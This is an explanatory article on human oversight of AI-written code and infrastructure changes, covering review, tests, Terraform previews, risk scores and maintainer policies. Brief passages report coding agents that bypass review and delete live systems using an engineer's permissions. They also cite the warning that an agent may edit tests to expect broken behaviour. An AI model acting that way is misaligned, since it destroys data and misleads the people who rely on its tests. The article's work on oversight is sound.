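# Human oversight of AI-generated changes to software and infrastructure

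## How a software change reaches production and who checks it

Human oversight of AI-generated changes is the practice of checking, limiting and taking responsibility for the changes that AI systems make to software and the computers it runs on. A *change* is any alteration to a running system's code, configuration, data structure or infrastructure, such as a corrected formula or a larger server. Until a few years ago, people wrote nearly all changes, and in many organisations a colleague read each one before it took effect. AI systems now write a large share of them, faster than people can read them. Many of these AI changes come from *coding agents*, which are AI systems that plan a task, edit files, run commands and submit the result with little step-by-step direction. An *AI-written change* is one whose content an AI system mostly produced, whoever submitted it.

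Today's checks on software changes developed when people wrote those changes. Two invented examples from an online shop show where the checks occur. In the first, the checkout applies a discount twice if the customer reloads the page, so the code needs a fix. In the second, the database that holds the shop's orders is running short of disk space, so the infrastructure needs a change.

### The code fix

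A change starts with a request, often only two or three sentences long. The author, a person or a coding agent, edits a separate copy of the shop's code, so customers see no difference yet. At this point only the author checks the change, and does so against their own reading of the request. If the shop lets customers combine a discount with a gift card, but the author takes the request to mean "one reduction per order", the code can do exactly what the author intended and still be wrong.

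Automated tests come next. A test is a small program that runs part of the code on a known input and compares the output with the expected one. For example, a test might load the checkout page twice with a 10% discount code on a $50 order and check that the total is $45. A server runs all the tests whenever the author uploads new work, and a failed test normally blocks the change. Tests catch only damage to behaviour that somebody thought to write down. An author who misread the request will also write the misreading into the new test, so the faulty code will pass it. Bauer (2025), in *The executive's guide*, a summary of what engineering teams told the code-hosting company GitHub, calls tests necessary but not sufficient.

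Running automated tests on an agent's change can be risky because the servers that run them often hold passwords and access keys, and the change can include edits to the scripts those servers execute. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that when the coding agent in Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, submits work, automated runs wait by default until a person has inspected the change and clicked a button. This also delays the test results. In March 2026, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* announced a setting that lets administrators turn off this approval requirement.

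The author then packages the fix as a *pull request*, a proposed change that others can inspect before it joins the shared code. It shows the lines that the author removed and added, with a description. *Code review* is the inspection of that proposal by a person or program other than its author. The reviewer considers whether the code does what the description promises and whether it opens a security hole, then approves it or asks for changes. Many of the problems that reviewers miss involve code that the pull request doesn't show, such as the invoicing code in another file that relied on the old behaviour. The platform also records an approval in the same way however long the reviewer spent on it.

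Teams can require a set number of approvals. When Copilot's agent wrote the change, approval from the person who assigned the task doesn't count toward that number, so another reviewer has to approve. Copilot can also review code, usually in under 30 seconds, but by default it only leaves comments, which don't count as approval. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators have been able to count its approval toward the required number since 1 September 2026. This option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files, such as the help pages but not the payment code. If the author adds new work after Copilot approves, the approval lapses, as a human reviewer's would. A team that requires one approval and turns the option on can accept a change that no second person has read.

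The *merge* adds the accepted change to the shared code. The platform automatically checks that the change has enough approvals, passes its tests, and doesn't clash with someone else's edit to the same lines. Two changes can each meet these conditions and still break each other. For example, a colleague's work on gift cards, merged the same morning, may depend on the function that the discount fix has just altered.

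Merged code doesn't affect customers until *deployment* puts it into service, which may happen minutes or weeks later. Careful teams use a *staged release*, putting the change into service for a small share of users or machines first and widening it if measurements stay normal. The *operator*, the person or team responsible for keeping the system running, chooses what to measure, and software usually monitors the results. A staged release catches faults that show up quickly and often, but it is weak against a *latent fault*, one already in service that does no harm until particular conditions occur. For example, if the fix fails only for orders placed at midnight on the last day of the month, releasing it to 1% of customers earlier in the month won't reveal the fault.

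Monitoring continues after release, counting errors, measuring response times, and alerting whoever is on call. It detects crashes much more readily than wrong answers. A checkout that charges $40 instead of $45 still returns a valid page, so an accountant may be the first to notice. Once someone notices a problem, the operator can order a *rollback*, which returns the system to its state before the change. For code, this usually means reinstalling the previous version, which is quick. Reinstalling the old code doesn't correct orders that customers have already paid for at the wrong price, so someone has to find and correct those separately.

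### The database resize

In principle, a change to the database follows the same route. Many teams that rent machines from a cloud provider describe their servers, networks and permissions in files, which tools use to build or alter the real ones. This practice is called *infrastructure as code*. To give the database more storage, the author edits a number in one of those files and opens a pull request. But ordinary software tests reveal little about a disk in Amazon's or Google's data centre, so the most important check is a preview of the changes, which the tool prints before making them.

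Terraform, a widely used tool of this kind from HashiCorp, calls its preview a plan. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains that Terraform reads the current state of the real resources, compares it with the files, and proposes the actions that would make the two match. The author reads the plan, and ideally the reviewer does too. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* gives a harmless example, a randomly generated name tied to a secret key. When the key changes, the plan marks the name "must be replaced", prints "forces replacement" beside the responsible setting, and ends with the count "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy".

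When Terraform replaces a cloud resource, it deletes the resource and creates another. It has to do this when a change affects a property that the provider offers no command for altering. The key to the plan's symbols describes the action as "destroy and then create replacement", and HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* confirms that destroying first is the default order. This is routine for a web server that stores no data, but a replacement database has only the settings in the file and none of the orders stored in the old one.

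When CloudFormation, a tool from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, replaces a database, it creates the new one first, redirects whatever depended on the old one, and then deletes the old one. The old database's data is lost unless someone has taken a snapshot (a saved copy) and told CloudFormation to load it into the new one. Replacement also deletes automatic snapshots and keeps only those a person made.

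Whether a resize leads to any of this depends on which settings the author changes. On AWS, adding disk space causes no interruption, moving to a more powerful machine causes some, and renaming the database causes it to be replaced. Changing the port number (part of the address programs use to reach the database) also causes a replacement, according to AWS's *Understand update behaviors of stack resources*. So an author who enlarges the disk as requested but also renames the database has proposed replacing the database.

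A worse case can arise on Google's cloud, where databases can enlarge their own disks. The documentation of Pulumi, another infrastructure-as-code tool, warns that if a disk has grown by itself while the file still states a size, the next run will attempt to delete the database to bring the disk to the stated size. Suppose the file says 100 gigabytes, the disk has since grown to 150, and someone asked for more room writes 120. The pull request appears to enlarge the disk, but it would actually shrink the live disk by 30 gigabytes. A running database on Google's cloud cannot shrink its disk, so the tool would try to delete the database. A reviewer cannot see this by comparing the old line with the new one, and a preview shows it only if the tool has first read the size of the live disk. Terraform does this by default, and HashiCorp notes that a plan can be incomplete or incorrect if the setting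 is switched off. Disk sizes have caused similar trouble for ordinary servers. GitLab's *Investigate ignore_changes for disk resizes in terraform* records engineers at GitLab, another code-hosting company, looking for a way to stop resizes from deleting and recreating machines. Their most likely remedy was to have Terraform ignore disk sizes, though the files would then no longer match the real disks.

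There are guards against an accidental replacement, and each has a gap:

- For Google databases, Pulumi's deletion protection is on by default and makes the deletion fail. An author who treats the failure as an obstacle can turn the protection off.
- On AWS the equivalent protection is off by default. A separate setting, which AWS's *UpdateReplacePolicy attribute* describes, keeps the old database or a snapshot of it after a replacement, provided somebody has added it beforehand.
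- Terraform has a rule called `prevent_destroy`, which HashiCorp suggests for databases and which rejects any plan that would destroy the resource. The rule sits in the same block of text as the resource's description, so an author who deletes the block deletes the guard, and Terraform then destroys the database.

Much therefore depends on someone reading the preview carefully. AWS calls its version a change set, and *Example change sets for CloudFormation stacks* lists one use as spotting replacements before they destroy data that nobody backed up. Pulumi's documentation has a short checklist for swapping a main database with its standby, which would also work for a resize. The preview should show nothing to add or destroy, no "must be replaced" anywhere, and an in-place update for every affected resource. But a plan lists actions without their consequences. "1 to destroy" looks the same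 whether it refers to a scratch machine or the shop's entire order history, and it may appear below forty harmless edits.

HashiCorp warns that other changes made between an early preview and the real run can alter a change's effect, so somebody should check the final plan again. A team can avoid this problem by saving a plan, because Terraform then performs only the actions in it. But Terraform runs a saved plan immediately, without asking for approval. In an automated process, the last human check is therefore the review of the saved plan, if there is one.

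The later safeguards help less here than they did with the discount fix. A shop with a single order database cannot try the resize on 1% of it first. Monitoring will detect a missing database within moments, but the orders will already be gone. Rolling back the file creates an empty database of the old size, and the shop must restore the orders from a backup, which won't include any placed after it was made.

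### When a coding agent is the author

An agent can follow this path too. In GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025), Copilot opens a pull request, uploads its changes and requests a review, then acts on comments only when someone with permission to edit the code mentions it by name. However, the checks don't suit agents and human authors equally well.

People write code about as fast as their colleagues can read it, but one engineer can run several agents in parallel and leave them working overnight. A long change takes an agent little more effort than a short one, though the reviewer needs more time for every added line. Bauer lists keeping changes small among the habits that teams are holding on to, so that the ease of writing code does not lead to pull requests too large to review.

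Agents can also describe a wrong change as clearly and confidently as a right one. When a colleague wrote a muddled description, it was a useful warning that they had not understood the problem. Reviewers of an agent's change lose that warning and may judge the description instead of the code. Bauer reports that developers make a related mistake with AI reviewers, taking a review with few comments as proof that the change is sound.

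If a change written by a person in October fails in March, colleagues can ask that person why they made it. An AI agent normally starts each task with no memory of earlier ones beyond the files and notes it can read. Unless someone kept the agent's instructions and the log of its work, the reasons for the change may not be recorded anywhere. Some of this information can be preserved in a *provenance record*, which is a lasting record of who or what wrote, checked and approved a change.

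The difference with the most serious consequences is that an agent may be able to skip the usual path to production. Agents that run on an engineer's computer often have that engineer's permissions. If the engineer can change the live database by typing a command, so can the agent, without a pull request or a preview that anyone reads. Agents have deleted live systems this way. Engineers have always had the same shortcut, and teams relied largely on them to use it cautiously.

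### What oversight is for

When a person carefully reviews a colleague's pull request, the review catches faults, keeps people's understanding of the system current, and makes someone answerable for the result. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) note that review has long served to find defects, spread knowledge, train newcomers, keep a team aware of its own work, and support governance.

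Once agents write the code, catching faults, understanding the system and taking responsibility for changes can easily become separate jobs. A set of tests can catch a fault in the discount code without anyone learning how discounts work. Over time that produces *comprehension debt*, the gap between the code a team runs and the code someone on the team understands. An engineer who approves a change without reading it only adds a name to the record. Another who reads the week's merged changes every Friday learns the system, but too late to keep a fault out of it. Jon Wiggins, a machine-learning engineer whom Bauer quotes, accepts responsibility for whatever an agent writes under Wiggins's name ("it's on me to clean it up"), but that doesn't settle how closely anyone has to read the code.

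Four views of how oversight should work give these jobs different weight. On the first view, a person should read every change before it merges, because careful reading does all three jobs at once. On the second, scrutiny should match risk, so an engineer studies the database resize closely while a spelling correction needs only automated checks. On the third, machines should do most of the checking, because only they can keep pace with AI-generated changes. On the fourth, faults will get past any review, so effort should go into limiting the damage in production through staged releases, fast rollback and a small *blast radius*, meaning how much of a system, and how many users, one failure can affect.

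They disagree on five questions. Are AI-written changes arriving faster than people can review them? What do human and AI reviewers catch, and what do they miss? Can a team stop a bad change before it spreads through connected systems? Do operators still understand the systems they run? Who is responsible for a change that no one read?

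## The view that a person should read every change

The first view is that a person other than the author should read every change before it merges, as many teams required before AI systems wrote much code. A group of Perl maintainers put this rule in writing after others in the Perl community objected to their AI-drafted changes. In *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026), they sum up their policy as "AI assists. Humans decide" and promise that a human maintainer will review every pull request before it merges, whoever or whatever drafted it.

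*AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (Osmani, 2026) makes the case for teams in more detail. Addy Osmani, an engineer who spent years on Google's Chrome browser, argues that the author of a change has to show that it works. Otherwise, the reviewer has to do it. The reviewer should be checking risk and intent, and learns how the system fits together by doing so. If nobody can explain an AI-written change, the engineer on call has to debug code that no colleague understands. Somebody also has to answer for the result, and Osmani quotes an old IBM training line, "A computer can never be held accountable." Greg Foster of Graphite, which sells code-review tools, says a company runs "a huge risk" if it ships code no fellow human has read or understood.

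A human reader is most useful for catching code that runs properly but is still a bad idea. Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data. His *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026) describes AI-written code that works as designed but addresses the wrong problem, meets a need that nobody has, or hides a symptom without fixing its cause. Tests rarely catch these faults, which Lamb acknowledges are also common in human work.

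Several of these advocates have a commercial interest in AI coding. Google sells AI coding tools, Osmani has a book out on AI-assisted engineering, and GitHub sells Copilot. In the guidance for engineering leaders, Bauer says teams are keeping human judgement about logic and about consistency with the existing code. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, by the company's developer advocate Andrea Griffiths, recommends running Copilot's review first, as "a prerequisite, not a replacement". Advice to keep a human step, even a slow one, may serve GitHub's interest, because customers probably accept coding agents more readily if they expect a person to stay in charge.

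### What review was for before AI

In 1976 Michael Fagan described the first form of code review, a formal inspection in which a group met to go through a program line by line. Inspections found defects but took so much time that most teams never adopted them. Modern code review, the lighter practice that replaced them, happens in a software tool, and reviewers comment when they have time.

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied what Microsoft's teams got from code review. They watched 17 people in 16 product teams review real changes, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the top reason people gave for reviewing, but only a small proportion of the comments concerned defects, mostly minor slips in logic. Teams also valued review because it helped them pass on knowledge,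 keep track of each other's work and find better solutions. These benefits and finding defects all depended on the reviewer understanding the change. The 570 comments came from discussions with at least two entries, so the sample leaves out reviews with a single remark or none.

These results weaken the case for review as a way to catch bugs and strengthen the case for it as a way to keep a team informed. A team that only wants fewer bugs could reasonably look for a method that takes less work.

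McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, studied defects in released versions of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which programmers use to display and analyse scientific and medical images. For each component they measured coverage (the share of changes that anyone reviewed) and participation (how much reviewers engaged with them). They estimated that low coverage was associated with up to two extra defects per component after release, and low participation with up to five. A longer version, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2015), in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices*, added reviewers' expertise and found that it also mattered. These are correlations, and a rushed deadline could cause both thin reviews and buggy code. But the larger estimate is for participation, so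 the research offers little support for approving every change without engaging with it.

### How a team enforces the rule

A *two-person rule* stops anyone from putting a change into service alone. On a code-hosting platform, it usually consists of a required approval plus a setting that blocks direct edits to the shared code. If an engineer instructs a coding agent and then approves its work, the request has an author and a reviewer, but only one person has been involved. GitHub closes this gap for Copilot by not counting the approval of the person who assigned it the task.

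The second person also needs to know the code. Teams handle this with a *code owners* file, which assigns each part of the code to people who must approve changes to it. In the online shop, the payments team would own the checkout and the database team the infrastructure files. The disk resize that also renamed the database would then go to an engineer likely to know that renaming the database would replace it. The file itself also needs an owner, because otherwise one careless merge could remove the approval requirement for every later change.

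Reviewers can also insist on evidence before they start reading. Osmani proposes a four-part "PR Contract" that authors fill in with each pull request. For the shop's discount fix it might read:

- **What and why:** the checkout applies a discount twice when a customer reloads the page, and this change stops it.
- **Proof:** a new test loads the page twice, and a screenshot shows a total of $45.
- **Risk and AI's part in it:** high, because this is payment code. An agent wrote both the fix and the test.
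- **Where to look:** should a gift card count as a discount?

The last line brings up the misunderstanding that an author's own tests would miss. Griffiths also requires that the new test offered as proof fail on the old code. A test that passes both before and after the fix doesn't show that the fix did anything, and an agent that can't write a failing test has probably misunderstood the bug. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, warns that an agent may break some behaviour and then edit an existing test to expect the broken result. Osmani therefore reads changes to tests more carefully than changes to the code.

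Evidence of this kind doesn't show why an agent made a change, and agents seldom record their reasons. Osmani quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Osmani proposes having the agent record what it was trying to do and what it ruled out, and attaching that record to the request.

The open-source compiler project LLVM requires contributors to read all AI-generated code before asking anyone else to review it. They must also label the code and be able to answer questions about it. Under the project's policy, newcomers should start with changes small enough to understand fully, and agents may not act in the project's spaces without human approval. If contributors comply, both the contributor and a reviewer will have read even a change that an agent wrote.

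Compliance is hard to check, however. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that open-source maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output, and found that contributors had disclosed using AI in only 14% of them. Careful contributors may well disclose more often, but the rule is needed for the careless ones.

### Production at reading speed

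If a person must read every change, a team can't merge more than its members can read. Some advocates of coding agents accept this limit. ezyang (2026), a programmer who blogs about running open-source projects with agents, suggests having agents repair failed test runs and do the mechanical parts of review, so that human reading is the only remaining delay.

Suppose a team has six engineers who each spend five hours a week reviewing, and a careful reader gets through 300 changed lines an hour. With one reader per change, the team can merge at most 6 × 5 × 300 = 9,000 lines a week. With two readers per change, the limit is 4,500. Rereading changes after corrections lowers the limit further, and adding more agents doesn't raise it.

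Griffiths suggests a shorter review, a ten-minute routine for an agent's pull request. The reviewer judges its size, checks whether it weakens the tests, searches for functions that duplicate existing ones, traces one critical path from input to output, checks security, and asks for evidence. At that pace, the six engineers could handle 180 requests a week. But ten minutes of careful reading covers only 50 lines at the assumed rate. Finishing a 200-line request in that time means reviewing 1,200 lines an hour, so most of the lines get a glance at best. The routine may be a sensible use of ten minutes, but it does not amount to reading every change. Even this routine would have taken the Perl maintainers about 96 hours for their 575 requests, or 32 hours a week.

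The arithmetic also treats an hour spent reading AI-written code like any other hour of work, but some reviewers find it much worse. In April 2026, GDAL maintainer Even Rouault declared the widely used map-data library's experiment with AI-written contributions a failure. Rouault (2026), in *AI/LLM tool policy*, cites the mental toll of reviewing and concludes that "humans aren't designed to be at the receiving end" of such material.

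How much a team loses by accepting the ceiling depends on how much of the extra code it needed. Lamb describes a request to DataFusion that began with more than 1,200 lines of changes and, after several rounds of review, was merged as 191 lines whose effect was easy to see. At 300 lines an hour, the merged version takes under 40 minutes to read, while the original would have taken more than four hours. Osmani makes a similar point with figures from GitClear, a company that measures programmers' output. Daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users, but by GitClear's measure of real productivity, they produced only about 12% more than they had a year earlier. Osmani treats the gap between the two numbers as code that people must review for little gain. That goes too far, because the first number compares users with other people and the second compares them with their earlier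 selves. GitClear also says that stronger developers were more likely to be in the AI group. Still, a team that merges a quarter of what its agents could write may lose much less than three quarters of the value.

### Limits on size and number

A limit on merged lines soon requires a limit on submissions, or the queue keeps growing. DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb used to feel that anyone who had learned the project well enough to contribute deserved a proper review, but gave up that principle once a short prompt could produce a pull request. DataFusion now limits contributors without editing rights to three open pull requests at a time, excluding drafts, so they have to choose which matter most. Maintainers also close pull requests sooner when the author ignores comments or replies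 with clearly unedited AI output.

GitHub has built some of these limits into its platform. Moraes and Wolf (2026), in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, present caps on open pull requests as a way for maintainers to manage volume. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced two stronger options, which let a project accept pull requests only from its collaborators or turn them off altogether. MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, reports that tldraw and Flue refuse all outside pull requests, partly because AI usually wrote them. Their maintainers prefer to run their own agents, so they still have plenty of AI-written code to check, but they choose the tasks.

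Griffiths would ask for a smaller change when the one submitted touches more than five unrelated files, or when the reviewer can't describe its purpose in one sentence. Under LLVM's "golden rule", a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time its maintainers take to review it, so they can reject even working code if it takes too long to review for what it adds.

The maintainers of the programming language OCaml faced such a case in November 2025, when Joel Reymont submitted more than 13,000 lines of AI-written code. The code was meant to make the compiler emit extra information in a format called DWARF, which standard debuggers need to work on compiled OCaml programs. Reymont had Anthropic's Claude Code write most of it over several days, while an OpenAI model reviewed the work and finished about the last tenth. Before he submitted it, one developer in the forum thread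 *Artisanal Coding Is Dead, Long Live Artisanal Coding!* had advised him to get an expert opinion before putting in more time. Another had asked him to help with DWARF work already under way in OxCaml, a variant of the language.

Gabriel Scherer, an OCaml maintainer, closed the pull request. According to 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*, Scherer objected that nobody had discussed the design first, that the project had too few reviewers for a change this size, and that maintaining it could be a long-term burden. The change also overlapped with the OxCaml work and raised a copyright problem, because the agent had named an OxCaml developer as the author of some files and Reymont hadn't questioned it. At the assumed reading rate, one person would need about 43 hours to read 13,000 lines, which is more time than the whole six-person team has for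 review in a week.

In *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, Reymont reports that the tests passed, that he had reviewed the work, and that he could follow and explain the implementation, though he couldn't have written it. By his account, the change already had one human reader willing to answer for it, but lacked a second with the time and expertise to check his work. He also noticed that maintainers of every project he had approached wanted discussion and agreement before they would look at code, which he found incompatible with the fastest way to use an agent. Maintainers can turn down a bad idea with much less effort during that early discussion than at any later point.

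### Salesforce's tools for larger changes

A company can't easily turn away its own employees' work, and Salesforce, which sells business software, tried to make large changes easier to read. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that AI tools increased the company's code volume by about 30%, and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Reviews took longer each quarter, but the time spent on the largest requests levelled off or even fell. Appajodu and Boyapati concluded that reviewers had stopped engaging with those requests, and that the company's "second-pair-of-eyes guarantee" was weakening.

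Salesforce concluded that the usual display suits only small changes, because it lists altered files one after another and leaves the reviewer to work out which edits belong together. Its internal tool, Prizm, tries to group related edits first. It divides a change into pieces without splitting functions or files, gathers the pieces into broad themes, and then merges related groups based on their dependencies, the files they share and how similar their purposes seem. A reviewer might then see a server change next to the button that relies on it, even if twenty files separate them in the ordinary list.

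Prizm also draws on the original task, earlier pull requests and past defects. It points to possible faults by file and line and shows its reasoning so that human reviewers, who still give the approval, can disagree. The full analysis of a large pull request can take five minutes, so it starts as soon as the author opens the request and usually finishes before anyone begins reading.

Appajodu and Boyapati describe early use of Prizm as a success but give no figures for defects or reading time before and after its introduction. The tool also adds a risk that the old file list did not have, because a reader who trusts Prizm's labels may skip a dangerous edit that has been wrongly grouped as routine tidying.

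### When reading becomes approving

Salesforce's falling review times are also evidence for the main objection to this view: under pressure, a team that must read everything ends up approving everything. The rule requires an approval, and a tired reviewer can give one without reading the change. The record then contains a *silent approval*, a human approval given without any comment, and the team believes it still has a safeguard that it has lost. Lamb sees the same tendency among open-source maintainers, who increasingly approve requests seemingly because a coding agent approved them first. Griffiths cites research in which reviewers felt better about approving agents' code although it was more repetitive.

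People who hold this view reply that empty approvals are a sign of overload, and that the solution is to admit less work. McIntosh and colleagues' results on participation support the claim about overload, and Lamb offers some practical examples of admitting less work. Lamb now reviews requests that others have already approved and asks for changes far more often. One author had submitted code buried in long explanatory comments. Lamb asked the author to read the comments and rewrite them in their own words, and over a few rounds the request shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164.

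The reply works best for a project that can refuse changes. DataFusion's queue was still growing in December 2026, and its maintainers were closing some requests they were unlikely ever to review. They can keep unread code out of the product as long as they let strangers' work wait or lapse. A manager will find it much harder to delay or drop a feature that customers are expecting and the manager's own engineers have finished.

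Close reading also teaches a team less when nobody takes responsibility for the code. Lamb, an open source maintainer, recalls in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026) enjoying reviews because they taught new techniques. Now comments often get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes, and neither side learns much. Refusing all AI-written work would be a crude response. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains a terminal library called SwiftTerm, estimates in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that about 80% of the requests it receives involve AI, and finds that such fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right over the past year. De Icaza is enraged, however, by contributors who paste a maintainer's comments into a chatbot and paste back the answer. Lamb similarly now gives priority to people who use the software and want to understand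 it.

Osmani has since stopped arguing that a person should read every change. In January, Osmani expected teams to keep human sign-off on every request, though people working alone could read only the key parts. By June, Osmani said of the idea that a human reads every line, "That is over", because the volume was too great. Osmani still holds that whoever clicks merge owns the result, but would now reserve close human reading for the changes where a mistake would do the most harm.

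## The view that scrutiny should follow the risk of the change

Osmani's later position summarizes the second view, that people should read closely only where a mistake would do the most harm. Its supporters argue that reviewers' attention is limited, which Agarwal and colleagues call a recurring theme in research on code review, and that most changes do no damage. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) counted 305 serious incidents against about 181,000 changes in one part of Meta over three months of 2023, or roughly one for every 600 changes. At Amazon's Prime Video the rate is about 5%, according to Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*. Even there, someone who reads changes in the order they arrive spends nearly all their time on harmless ones. If a team could tell in advance which few changes were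 dangerous, the same hours of reading would prevent more damage.

### Estimating the risk

The risk of a change depends on how likely it is to cause a failure and how much harm that failure would do. A change that touches many files, or complicated ones, is more likely to cause a failure because its author has more to misunderstand. Code that many other parts of a system depend on is also risky to alter, because nobody can foresee every effect. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that 1% of a project's files were involved in more than 60% of the defects its customers reported. In the paper's own models, one of the best predictors was whether an earlier change to the same file had caused an incident.

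Permissions and reversibility mainly affect how much harm a faulty change can do. A change that lets a program read customers' card details can do more harm than one that recolours a button, even if both are equally likely to contain a fault. The online shop can undo its discount fix, but not the deletion of its order database. Meta makes some allowance for reversibility. A change's author there can clear a high-risk warning by adding a safe way to switch the change off, according to *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues.

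A team can sort changes by such signs with simple rules of thumb, or it can fit a statistical model to its past incidents. Meta calls its model the Diff Risk Score ("diff" is the company's word for a change). An early version used logistic regression, which multiplies each sign by a weight, adds the results into a total *z*, and converts that total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Fitting the model means choosing the weights that best account for which past changes caused incidents. The signs Meta used included the share of a file that the change altered, the number of files, past incidents in the same folder, whether the code belonged to a critical service, and how many changes the author had made before.

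A model like this doesn't take into account what the new code does. It can flag a change that only adds comments, which can't cause an incident, because an earlier change to the same file caused one. Abreu and colleagues therefore took a language model already trained on Meta's past changes and trained it further on examples labelled as harmful or harmless. They used the probability it assigned to the "harmful" label as the new score.

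### How many incidents a score catches

A company can hold back any share of its changes for extra scrutiny, so the useful measure is how many incidents it would catch at each share. Holding back 10% at random would catch about 10% of incidents. Abreu and colleagues tested both models on changes from July to early October 2023, after the period they had used for training:

| Share of changes held back | Incidents caught, logistic regression | Incidents caught, language model |
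|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The score has since improved. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives 60% as an example of what the score catches when it flags 10% of changes.

In these results, a harmful change counts as "caught" if it was among those held back. Someone still has to find the fault in it, and most of the other changes held back are harmless. At the 10% level in the 2023 test, Meta would have held back about 18,100 changes to catch 129 harmful ones, or about one in 140. A reviewer who has found nothing in a hundred flagged changes may well read the next one less carefully.

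The scores identified risky changes better than expert judgement did. Meta used to ask experts to list the most sensitive parts of the code, and it restricted any changes to them during *code freezes*, periods such as the holiday shopping season when a company limits changes. When Mockus and colleagues applied these lists to past data, they found that the lists would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of incidents. With the same number of changes held back, a model that scored individual files would have caught 56% of incidents, and one that scored the whole change would have caught 60.8%.

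Meta used the last of these models during a winter freeze and held back only 16% of changes. Engineers merged 42% more changes than in the previous winter, while incidents fell by 52%. Other things may have changed between the two winters, so the model may not account for all of the difference. Meta (2025) also reports that during a major partner event in 2024, the score let engineers merge more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked. It describes the effect on production as "minimal" but gives no number.

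Prime Video's results look better still, though they come from only 149 harmful changes and 2,831 harmless ones. Based on the figures Kurup and colleagues report, their best model would flag about 4% of all changes and catch 79% of the harmful ones. They also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose language model, to judge the risk of each change, giving it a few labelled examples. It caught about the same share of harmful changes but flagged a quarter of all changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is now more than a year old, and newer models may do better. The test also mixed older and newer changes at random, which is usually easier than predicting which future changes will be harmful. Prime Video had yet to try its model during live events.

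All of these models score code. Meta says configuration changes are another large source of incidents, and its models for them are at an earlier stage. Risk scores are therefore least developed for changes like the shop's database resize.

### Rules and automatic approval

A team can know that deleting a database is dangerous without estimating a probability. It can set a rule that if the plan for a change would delete or replace a database, the run stops until one of two named people approves it. A short program can enforce this rule because the plan lists every action. The rule would stop the resize that also renamed the shop's database, no matter how short the pull request was or who wrote it.

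Such a rule only covers dangers that somebody has thought of. It also has to be stored where whoever makes a change can't edit it, and an agent with direct access to the live database would bypass it.

Rules can also let safe changes through without a human reader. GitHub's option to count Copilot's approval for chosen files is a simple version of this. Meta's system, RADAR, is more elaborate. Many of the changes it handles come from a coding agent that follows *runbooks*, standing instructions for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. To merge without human review, one of these changes has to pass several checks:

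1. **Scope.** It can't touch open-source code, code subject to US financial-reporting controls, or anything that requires extra reviews.
2. **Track record.** Over the previous 60 days, its runbook must have caused no incidents and had few changes reversed or rejected. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents, and it excludes those with "test" in their names so that the agent doesn't alter tests unsupervised.
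3. **Risk score.** It must rank among the safest 20% of changes, or the safest 50% if Meta has put the runbook on a trusted list.
4. **AI review.** A language model reads the code and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that it is safe, with no sign of risk.

Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes, and approved changes merge after a delay, during which a person can reject them. The default is stricter for changes by human authors, with only the safest 5% qualifying. That may be because a runbook does one narrow job, whereas an engineer can make any kind of change.

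By the time Adams and colleagues wrote, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Engineers reversed the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those it reviewed caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes that already look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents even if its checks add nothing. Adams and colleagues don't compare them with equally low-risk changes that people reviewed, which would be fairer. They acknowledge that changes weren't assigned to RADAR at random.

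### Forty reviews for 200 changes

An invented example shows how much a team could gain by ordering its reviews. A company makes 200 changes a week, has time to review 40 of them properly, and sorts them into three classes:

- **High risk:** 20 changes, each with a 5% chance of a failure costing $100,000. The expected loss is 20 × 0.05 × $100,000 = $100,000 a week.
- **Medium risk:** 60 changes, each with a 2% chance of a failure costing $10,000, for an expected loss of $12,000.
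- **Low risk:** 120 changes, each with a 0.5% chance of a failure costing $1,000, for an expected loss of $600.

Without review, the company can expect to lose $112,600 a week. Suppose a review halves a change's chance of failure. If reviewers choose 40 changes at random, they read a fifth of each class on average and prevent a tenth of the loss, or $11,260. If they start with the riskiest, they read all 20 high-risk changes and 20 medium-risk ones. Those 40 changes account for $104,000 of the expected loss, so reviewing them prevents $52,000, more than four times as much for the same work.

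This assumes that every change is in the right class. Suppose instead that the score mistakes some high-risk changes for low-risk ones, so nobody reads them, and reviewers spend the spare time on medium-risk changes:

| How reviewers choose | Loss prevented per week | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| By score, which recognises all 20 high-risk changes | $52,000 | $60,600 |
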